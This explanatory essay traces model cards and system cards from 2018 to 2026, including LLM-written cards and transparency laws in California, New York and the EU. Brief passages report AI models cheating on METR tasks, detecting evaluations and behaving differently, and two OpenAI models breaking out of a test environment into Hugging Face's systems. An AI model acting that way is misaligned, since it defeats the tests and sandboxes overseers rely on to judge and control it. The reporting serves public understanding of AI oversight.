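In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 developers who write model cards. All were in the United States or Europe and had published generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub.

Some developers left things out on purpose. One asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. Another worried about legal trouble because some of his training data was under copyright. Developers with that worry might give a dataset's size and little else. A third worked for a start-up that advertised efficient models. He believed that tests for bias and hallucination existed, but efficiency came first.

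Others didn't know what to write. One developer had earlier built a program that detected empathy in text, and he could say exactly what it was for. He saw no way to do the same for a language model that people might use for anything. Another had built a model for writing stories and found no good benchmark for storytelling. He left standard test scores off his card because a maths test doesn't measure how well a model writes fiction.

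Readers also gave developers little reason to put more effort into the cards. One developer, whose team had written at length about ethics, never heard back from anyone about the section on bias and limitations. Another said that users approved of such a section but didn't find it necessary.

Several developers also thought the job was someone else's. One reasoned that the biases of a public dataset were already known and that other people were probably testing for them. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card to make clear that the team was not liable for what users did.

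Thirteen volunteers can show which reasons exist but not how common each one is. The difference between the reasons still matters, because a clearer heading or a ready-made test might help a developer who doesn't know what to write but would do little for one who prefers not to say.

Puhlfürß and colleagues partly blame the original template, which placed ethics near the end and described it vaguely. They compared 26 sets of guidelines on ethical AI with ten model cards, five of which earlier studies had praised. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, the training or the results, but none explained how the developer protected the privacy of the people in the data, which many of the guidelines asked for. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 template did ask about sensitive data.

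If developers skip a section because they forget it or don't understand it, a reminder at the right moment should help. Bhat and colleagues built a tool called DocML that gives such reminders in a panel beside the notebook where a data scientist writes code. The panel lists the template's sections, with a short description and example cards, and warns users about empty sections before they export the card.

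They tested DocML on 16 people, half of whom were randomly assigned to use it. Everyone corrected and completed a poor model card, then built a new model and updated the documentation, with about 20 minutes for each task. Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of the eight without it did. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be assigned to DocML. The researchers had also just told every participant about model cards, so the test can't show how a reminder affects a developer who has never thought about them.

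### Cards written by language models

Another approach is to have a language model write the card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, built two tools and tried them on 48 popular models with long, detailed cards. The first tool rearranges an existing card under the headings of the original template, plus two new ones on how to use the model and what hardware it needs. If the card has no information for a heading, the tool is meant to write "Not available". The second tool writes a new card from the model's other files and its research paper, without using the existing card.

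The first tool carried over the gaps, as it was meant to. Of the 48 rearranged cards, 44 had no results for combinations of groups, the breakdown that Mitchell and colleagues had considered so important. But the tool also hid some gaps. In 15 cards it added ethics text with no basis in the original, and in 10 it copied in the template's own description of what the section should contain. A hurried reader could mistake this text for an answer, and a survey based on keywords could count it as one.

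The second tool drew on research papers, which can contain what a card leaves out, and it found more on some technical points. The number of cards with nothing on how the developers had prepared the training data fell from 20 to 7, although the number that did not describe the training data itself rose from 3 to 17. Little changed on the neglected topics. Forty-one cards still had no results for combinations of groups, and the number with nothing on ethics rose from 13 to 15.

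Toma and colleagues also scored how closely the new cards resembled the old ones. Some of the highest-scoring sections were empty or nearly empty in both versions, so a tool can score well on this kind of measure by leaving out the same information as the original card.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, ran a larger test in which ten language models wrote 2,541 model and dataset cards from research papers alone. On average, they completed more than 70 per cent of the expected fields on model details, but less than half of those on ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to sources that contain too little information. Yet the amount of information available explained only 31 per cent of the variation in completeness, and the best model barely improved when it could also read the code repository and the Hugging Face page, so language models evidently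 also miss some of what their sources contain.

The real gaps may be larger than this test could detect. The expected fields came from reference cards, which a group of language models had compiled from the paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page. Two of those models were also among the ten under test. If all three sources left out a topic, the reference card would normally leave it out too, and omitting it would not lower a language model's score.

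Zhang and colleagues warn that omissions could spread as people reuse generated cards, though neither they nor Toma and colleagues traced an omission from one card to another. Both groups built their software around the 2018 headings, with a few additions. Such software cannot supply the results of tests that nobody ran, but it makes the familiar template easier to use, which gives the next developer another reason to choose it.

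## How AI developers turned the model card into the system card

Most cards on Hugging Face stayed short, but the largest developers' cards for their own models kept growing. OpenAI's card for GPT-2 was a 69-line text file in 2019, and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages long in June 2026. Both descend from the 2018 model card paper. By 2026, though, the largest developers' cards were mainly about what a model might do wrong, or help people do wrong, and how the developer tries to prevent it.

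### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card* (2019) credits Mitchell and colleagues in its first lines and follows their template by giving the model's date, type, version, uses and evaluation data. OpenAI advised against any use that required the generated text to be true. It had more trouble with test results, writing that it was "currently difficult to know what disciplined testing procedures can be applied" to such a model and asking other researchers to look into the question.

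When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November 2019, it added two results to the card. First, OpenAI's tests for gender, racial and religious bias had found no significant difference between the two largest versions. Readers could conclude that both needed equal care, but they could not tell how well either version served any group of people. Second, OpenAI had trained a detector to recognise GPT-2's writing, and it was right about 95 per cent of the time. The 2018 template had no heading for defences against misuse, so OpenAI put this result among the general caveats.

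Other people reused the card's text. Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, the card for one of the smaller versions, quotes OpenAI's lists of uses under newer headings such as "downstream use". OpenAI also put a model card for GPT-3 in that model's public repository, which it last changed in September 2020, according to the *GPT-3* entry in Ecosyste.ms' directory of open-source software.

Meta introduced its system cards in February 2022, mainly to explain how its AI systems work rather than to report their dangers. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document showing a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses people's data. The first card explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that a model card could not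 explain a whole system, because the same image classifier might be used to flag harmful posts in one product and to recommend posts in another. Meta wanted both ordinary users and experts to understand the cards. It also foresaw that a system would keep changing after its card came out and that too much detail could help an attacker, problems that later cards share.

Within months, OpenAI adopted the name for a different kind of document. In April 2022 it began a preview of DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) describes the participants as a limited number of trusted users. The accompanying document was titled "Risks and Limitations", but a link in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows that the file was named "system-card.md". An article in the AI Incident Database quotes the document's warning that even a harmless preview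 could motivate others to invest more in similar technology. A model card in the 2018 style would probably not have covered a release's effect on competitors.

According to the same article, OpenAI had let companies build products on GPT-3 while scholars were still probing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, conceded in an interview that this might have to change for future models. The article described the limited preview of DALL·E 2 as a step in that direction.

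OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, is the first system card that closely resembles today's. It ran to about 60 pages and listed twelve areas of risk, including false statements, weapons, cybersecurity, privacy, economic effects and users' overreliance on the model. More than 50 outside experts had probed GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. The card compared the version OpenAI launched with an early one that had few safeguards, so readers could see some of what the safeguards achieved. It also reported a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which found that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources without human help.

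Most of the 2018 template was about how well a model works for different groups. That subject became part of one of the twelve risk areas, and OpenAI relied largely on the experts' impressions for evidence about it. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that this had probably influenced what they looked for.

The system card filled one gap in the old format. Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card to accompany a model after a review had approved its release, whereas OpenAI's system card described part of the review itself. But OpenAI still ran that review, wrote it up and published the result at launch. It was testing the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had cherry-picked the examples of harmful output.

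OpenAI seems to have known that its choice of headings could influence others. It wrote in a footnote that the twelve areas were not meant as an ideal classification, and admitted that saying so would not stop the list from favouring some ways of seeing the problem.

### Anthropic and Google change the name later

Anthropic changed the contents of its model cards before it changed their name. Its *Model Card Claude 3*, from March 2024, covered capabilities, safety, effects on society and the assessments of catastrophic risk that the company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out three months later and outperformed the best Claude 3 model, but the *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* only updated the main results, on the grounds that the new model was an evolution of the Claude 3 family. Anthropic had changed the name by the time it published its *System Card*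 (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Google's documents have changed most in size. Its card for PaLM 2, a 2023 language model, took up three pages at the back of a technical report. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that the card covered intended uses and known limitations, and that Google had published no card for Bard, the chatbot that ran on PaLM 2. In October 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Argon with a "Safety & Security Report" of more than 90 pages.

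OpenAI now uses both names. Most documents listed on its *Deployment safety* page are system cards or addenda to them, but the classifier for images of child sexual abuse has a "model card", the older format designed for that kind of software.

### Training data disappears from view

The section on training data shrank as the cards grew. Meta's card for LLaMA, a language model from early 2023, listed the sources of its training data and their shares. As NTIA recounts, 67 per cent of the text came from CCNet and 15 per cent from C4, two filtered collections of web pages. GitHub, Wikipedia and books contributed 4.5 per cent each, and scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange made up the rest. Readers worried about copyrighted books or insecure code could at least see that the training data included books and code.

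In July 2023, the card for the next version, Llama 2, described the training data only as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources" that included nothing from Meta's own products or services. OpenAI had disclosed even less in March. Its technical report on GPT-4 mentioned public data and data licensed from others, but the company withheld details of the dataset, the training method, the computing power and even the size of the model, citing competition and safety.

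Mitchell and colleagues' template had always let developers withhold details of proprietary data. But that exception doesn't explain why Meta disclosed so much in March and so little in July, when it was documenting a similar product under the same kind of heading. Meta must have decided to disclose less. BigScience, a research collaboration, by contrast published a concise model card for its model BLOOMZ and a separate, detailed card for the data. NTIA pointed out that when a card gives little detail, readers often can't tell whether its author is hiding information or doesn't have it.

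The 2026 cards have not reversed the trend. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on data and training fills about one of more than 70 pages. The "Model Training" section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also about a page long. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic (2026) lists publicly available online material, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic data from other models as training data. It gives no proportions and does not name the other models, so readers cannot tell which models' behaviour Opus 5.5 might have picked up.

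### How a card became expected

Developers copied each other openly. NTIA found that they often said they were following Mitchell and colleagues, and that Google, OpenAI and Meta had all cited the 2018 paper in their 2023 reports. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to the GPT-4 card that the document "takes inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards", and repeated the sentence in the card for DALL·E 3. This is good evidence that the idea and the name spread by imitation, but weaker evidence that the fields did, because NTIA also found that the cards differed greatly in coverage and depth.

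Some companies then committed to publishing model cards. Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing*, written when Claude 2 was the company's latest model, promised a model card with every future release.

By 2025 late and missing cards were causing public complaints:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a card only in mid-April, after outside experts had objected. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking an international safety pledge.
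- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it would not get one because it was not a frontier model.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this in public, and a short card followed in August.
- OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, did not cover the Pro version of the model, and critics complained that GPT-5.4 Pro had no card.

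In three of these four cases, the developer could argue that a card was not required yet, or at all, because the model was experimental, not at the frontier, or a variant of one that had a card. There was no agreed rule about which releases needed a card, although California law has since made part of what was expected a legal requirement.

This pressure works somewhat like the bonus in Arthur's model, since each company that publishes a card makes it more noticeable when another doesn't. But it mainly encourages companies to publish a card of some kind, because anyone can see on launch day that a card is missing, while only a careful reader will notice that it has no section on, say, where the training data came from.

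A few people do read that carefully. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews most major cards at length. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the section numbers of OpenAI's November card and skips what looked exactly as expected. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, he explains that new cards now come so often that he concentrates on what has changed. Such a reader can check a card more easily if it has the same headings as the last one, which gives a company some reason to keep its headings even if no other company uses them.

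Developers also revise cards after publication. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. It added that finding no failures in the tests did not prove the model was reliable everywhere. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card two days after release, mostly for small errors such as the wrong model name on some charts. A change log lets readers see corrections, but people who read the card on launch day may already have formed their opinions.

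### The cards of 2026 side by side

The three leading American developers all published major cards in September and October 2026. Newer models have since come out, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
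| Published | September | 3 September | October |
| Name of document | System card | System card | Safety & Security Report |
| Length | Over 200 pages | Over 70 pages, about 28,000 words | Over 90 pages |
| Outside testers | Include METR, a research group | Include the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Independent testers for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation |

The three differ more than their page counts show. Of the first 70 pages of OpenAI's card, 23 are about alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developer and users intend. Another 28 are about monitorability, or how reliably someone can catch misbehaviour by watching the model, for instance by reading its written reasoning. Health gets two pages, false statements get one, and the chapter on how OpenAI uses the model internally takes up less than a page. None of the headings before page 71, where the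 assessment of the most serious dangers begins, is about bias or performance by demographic group.

Google arranges its report mainly by type of danger. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons take up 12 pages, cybersecurity 7 and harmful manipulation 15. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, takes up at least 30. For each of the first three dangers, Google describes how the harm might happen, compares the model with Google's own thresholds and reports on outside testing. Some headings are conclusions, such as "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

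All three companies test whether their models can help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and whether they can automate AI research. Manipulation is the subject of the longest of Google's three sections on misuse, but it is not one of the three categories tracked in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Anthropic also gives an overall verdict on some risks. In the Fable 5.1 card, it rates the risk that a misaligned model causes catastrophic harm as "low". It had raised this estimate from "very low" in a separate risk report in August, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Such a verdict is easier to follow than dozens of test scores, but Anthropic is judging its own product.

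The order of contents is fairly stable in Anthropic's cards. Its June card for Fable 5 and its autumn cards for three other models all put capabilities in section 8. OpenAI is less consistent. Its most important chapter, the assessment of serious dangers, was chapter 10 of the GPT-6 Astra card and chapter 2 of the GPT-6.2 card eleven weeks later, so the old layout did not prevent the company from changing the order.

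The short model card has meanwhile returned as a summary of the system card. Anthropic's Transparency Hub condenses each system card under headings such as "acceptable uses", "training data" and "testing methods and results", much as a model card would have done in 2019. The hub also covers fairness, but in the treatment of political views. Anthropic gave 1,350 pairs of requests to Claude Sonnet 5.5, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides, and another Claude model judged whether it had treated both sides alike. Sonnet 5.5 did so 97.9 per cent of the time without added instructions, up from 86.2 per cent for its predecessor. The test doesn't measure whether the model works as well for a Black user as for a White one.

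### An attempt to put them on trading cards

In September 2026, Free Systems, a newsletter on technology and politics, tried to make the cards comparable. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and the pages published with them, then tried to fit the most useful parts of each release onto something the size of a Pokémon card.

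By one estimate, the average system card is about 30,700 words long. If all 22 documents studied were that long, they would total about 675,000 words, so the average presumably leaves out the shorter ones called model cards. Comparing four average system cards would mean reading more than 120,000 words, about as much as a long novel.

The cards were hard to compare, and not only because of their length. Some consisted mostly of capability scores, while others concentrated on safety tests or the decision to release, and the number of measurements ranged from a handful to dozens. Companies often ran their own tests, which nobody else used, sometimes for the good reason that existing tests missed what they were worried about. Even when two companies reported the same test, they might have used different versions of it or given their models different tools. The best models all scored near the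 maximum on several older tests, so small differences meant little. Some models could also detect when they were being tested and behaved differently, which made even comparisons using the same test under the same conditions hard to trust.

Free Systems' published set, *Model Cards*, covers 28 models from nine developers, including nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, two from Google and one from xAI. Campsie and colleagues noted that Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first xAI model with extensive documentation. Each trading card describes a few results in plain words. GPT-6 Astra's card, for example, includes a capability score of 99 and a note that the model still leaves much of the work unfinished in tests of business tasks.

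Mitchell and colleagues hoped a standard card would let people compare models, but eight years later, attempting that comparison took a separate project. A stricter template could solve some of the problems Campsie and colleagues ran into, for instance by requiring every developer to run a few common tests under the same conditions and state the version used. It would help less with tests that have become too easy, and it would not help when a model recognises the tests.

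## How laws adopted the existing formats

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most capable AI models. It sets out a short list of facts for companies to publish and lets them do so in the cards they were already producing. Legislators could have ended some of the existing confusion by designing a new document and requiring every developer to run the same tests.

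In the law's opening findings, the legislators noted that the major developers had already made it "an industry best practice" to voluntarily publish frameworks, documents that describe how a company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. But not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, so the legislators concluded that it should be mandatory, standardised and objective. A company with a thorough card already met most of the minimum requirements they set.

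Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required yearly audits by independent assessors and a way to shut a model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists both among the provisions missing from the 2025 law and notes that legislators also removed requirements to disclose testing. The remaining requirements were closer to what the largest companies were already doing.

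### What developers have to publish

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its developer must publish a transparency report no later than the model's release. Every report must include seven items. Large frontier developers (those whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year) must add four summaries about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaped control.

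The table compares the items in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of the law on publication, with the original model card.

| Required by SB 53 | Closest part of the original model card | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Model details | Almost nothing |
| A way to contact the developer | Model details, which asked where to send questions | Almost nothing |
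| Release date | Model details | Nothing |
| Languages | No separate entry | A separate entry |
| Kinds of output, such as text or images | Model details, under the type of model | A separate entry |
| Intended uses | Intended use | Nothing |
| Restrictions on use | Out-of-scope uses and licence | Covers rules for users, where the card mostly gave warnings |
| *Large developers:* assessments of catastrophic risk | Ethical considerations | A defined set of dangers, assessed under a published framework |
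| *Large developers:* results of those assessments | Ethical considerations | The same |
| *Large developers:* how far outside evaluators were involved | None | All of it |
| *Large developers:* other steps taken under the framework | None | All of it |

Nothing in the list corresponds to the template's five sections on how well a model works and for whom. The summaries of risk assessments include some test results, but only for catastrophic dangers, so a company can comply without publishing any figures on bias.

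A developer below the revenue threshold could meet its whole duty with a web address, a contact form and five short entries: "3 March 2027; English and Spanish; text; general assistance; no unlawful use." The law doesn't define "intended uses", so "general assistance" might well be enough. It also doesn't set a minimum length for the large developers' summaries.

The leading companies' cards already contain far more than SB 53 requires, so the law matters most for a company that would otherwise publish late or not at all. A large frontier developer that released a frontier model today with no safety results, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would break the law. Calling the model experimental would help only if the developer were sharing it mainly so that others could help develop or evaluate it.

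A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would not apply to that model. The law covers "substantially modified" versions of a model, but each large developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its own framework, so the arguments of 2025 over which variants needed a card could continue.

### What the clause on cards preserves

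A developer complies if it publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". The developer doesn't have to write a separate document, but the card must still include every required item.

SB 53 does not define "model card" or "system card," so the clause does more to preserve the card's name than its fields. A developer could drop every heading from the original template, or put the information in another document, and still comply.

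It could still strengthen the fields over time, much as court rulings make a standard contract clause more attractive. If California's attorney general accepts a company's summary of a risk assessment, the company's lawyers will probably recommend the same wording next time, and other companies' lawyers may copy it.

### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact a required document when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

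This is stricter than the model card's exception for proprietary data, because readers can see from a labelled redaction that the developer has the information and is withholding it. But a developer only needs to redact what it has written down. SB 53 doesn't require a description of the training data, so a developer can leave one out without explanation. It can also leave a great deal out of a summary without redacting anything.

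The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company big enough to count as a large frontier developer, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may deter more than the fine. The ban may also discourage companies from making detailed claims about their safeguards, since these give them more to defend in court than vague claims do and the law requires only a summary.

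### Why reports on internal use stay confidential

Developers may use a model internally for a long time before they release it, while few outsiders know what it can do. A transparency report doesn't cover this period, because legislators kept the timing of the original model card and the duty to report begins when a developer makes the model available to a third party.

A large frontier developer must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by filing a request.

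Legislators justified the secrecy in the closing sections of SB 53 by saying that the information in these assessments might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if the public could read it. Companies also have reasons to welcome secrecy, since competitors could use an assessment of an unreleased model to learn what is coming, and thieves could use it to decide what to steal. Companies may also be more candid with an official than with the public. But outside researchers cannot check whether the assessments are any good.

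The framework that a large developer publishes must describe how the developer assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. From 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised information about serious safety incidents, but it does not have to report on the summaries of internal use.

### New York copies the list

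New York's legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that did not require public transparency reports. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same seven items and four summaries as SB 53, in the same order. Its clause on system cards and model cards matches SB 53's nearly word for word, as does its finding that the major developers' voluntary practice was not enough.

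This is much stronger evidence of copying than the shared name of two companies' cards. The copying also creates the kind of bonus that Arthur described, since a developer can reuse its California card in New York, and each further state that copies the list makes that card more useful. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, and it defends required transparency as a starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

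New York added some requirements. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must register with the state and help pay for its oversight. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the final version does not require outside audits.

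On 17 November New York's attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services has opened registration, EconoTimes reports in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Few developers will have to register. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. The law will therefore leave most of the cards on Hugging Face as they are.

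### The European form

The European Union wrote its own format. Annex XI of its AI Act lists what developers of general-purpose models must document for regulators, and Annex XII lists what they must document for downstream developers, who build products or further models on those models. The EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) combines the two lists in a single *Model Documentation Form*. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove compliance with the Act. Companies that sign must record everything the form covers and keep old versions for ten years after the model reaches the market.

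The recommended lengths for written answers in the *Model Documentation Form* add up to about 3,000 words, a tenth of the length of the average system card. Crosses beside each entry show who may see the answer: downstream developers, national authorities or the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models.

| Information | Downstream developers | National authorities | AI Office |
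|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any earlier model that the developer modified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data source, as ticked boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Yes | No | No |
| How the developer obtained the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for the main training decisions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters, a measure of model size | A range | A range | Two significant figures |
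| Computing power used in training | No | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |
| Energy used in training | No | Yes | Yes |

Companies should give downstream developers their part of the documentation without being asked, but the authorities must request theirs. Oliver and Bommasani explain in their introduction to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* that each request must state its legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary. The Code merely encourages companies to consider publishing any of the documentation.

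Some entries require much more than companies volunteer. A developer must describe the models and methods it used to generate synthetic training data, whereas Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions such data without naming the models. But downstream developers see only a ticked box for synthetic data. The entry for earlier models won't help them much, because it covers only models that the developer modified or fine-tuned. A company that trained a new model from scratch on another model's answers could truthfully write "N/A" there.

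The European form's entry on intended uses is weaker than the one in the original model card, which covered both intended and out-of-scope uses. Developers can describe either one in the European form, based on what they already state in their terms, technical documentation and marketing. If a description would conflict with the model's licence, they can write "N/A" here too.

The form covers the data used for testing but has no entry for the test results. A downstream developer who needs to know about a model's capabilities and limitations has to ask, and should normally get an answer within 14 days.

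The AI Act covers test results in a separate set of duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Annex XI requires developers of these models to document evaluation results and adversarial testing. Under the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, they also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which covers the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The chapter calls for a published summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Google's public document on Gemini 4 Argon has almost the same title as the report to the AI Office, so the European report may already be influencing what companies publish voluntarily.

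### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office could do little to enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. Since then, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so European fines could be far larger than those in California or New York.

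The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty companies got requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency. The companies asked about copyright and transparency included some that had not published a summary of their training content. The AI Act requires companies to publish this summary, so European law is bringing back some of the information that Meta and others dropped from their cards in 2023.

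On 11 September a Commission spokesman called the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" was true of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but requests for information are an early use of those powers. Some of the national authorities in the form's middle column are further behind. By March only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

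Gao also describes a weakness of documents that regulators see only on request. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act can also apply to some models that a company uses internally and never releases to the public.

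### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It asks each company to set up four layers of checks on itself, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

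News accounts of the Accord mention no public report and no format for one. In October a federal task force told the companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). An auditor may see much more than any card contains, but readers will benefit only if somebody publishes the findings, which the January standards could still require.

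### How easily the lists can change

Most of the information that companies would not have volunteered now goes to officials. The public disclosures required by the American laws largely repeat what the leading cards already contained. But companies that used to publish this information by choice can no longer quietly stop, which is a worthwhile protection even if the list of required disclosures is poor.

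A poor list does more harm if it is hard to amend. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model if necessary. It doesn't have to review the list of items, and only the legislature can add an item. In Europe, the Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII as the technology develops. New York's new office may write rules that add reporting or publication requirements.

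Suppose researchers showed that every report should name the models whose outputs the developer used for training. California would need a new statute to require this, while New York's office could start drafting a rule. If that rule made developers publish the names, people in California could read them too. Companies would oppose the rule if they regarded the names as trade secrets, and the redaction clause might let them withhold the names as long as they told readers they had done so.

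## What evaluation results leave out about the test

California's law requires large developers to summarise the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but not to explain how they ran the tests. Without that explanation, readers can badly misread the results. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of task it could finish about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it left them out, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for that last figure. METR published all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement. If it had published only one, readers would not have seen how much the result depended on the way it counted cheating.

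### What a score depends on

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 47 per cent on a biology test and concludes that the model could not help anyone build a weapon. A reader needs to know a good deal about the test to judge that conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a report should include, with a reason and an example answer for each item.

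A score alone doesn't show which danger the test relates to. A state laboratory designing a new virus needs different help from a few amateurs trying to copy a known one. One specimen describes amateurs with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, who would struggle most with laboratory technique. A test on fixing failed experiments is much more relevant to them than a test of textbook facts. The research group Epoch AI found that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, after mostly scoring below experts in early 2023. Readers can no longer infer much from a high score on one of those tests about what a model could do for an amateur in a laboratory.

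The number of questions in a test limits how precise any score can be. The guide *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. A rival that answers 87 correctly has an interval of about 79 to 92 per cent, so its four-point lead may be due to chance.

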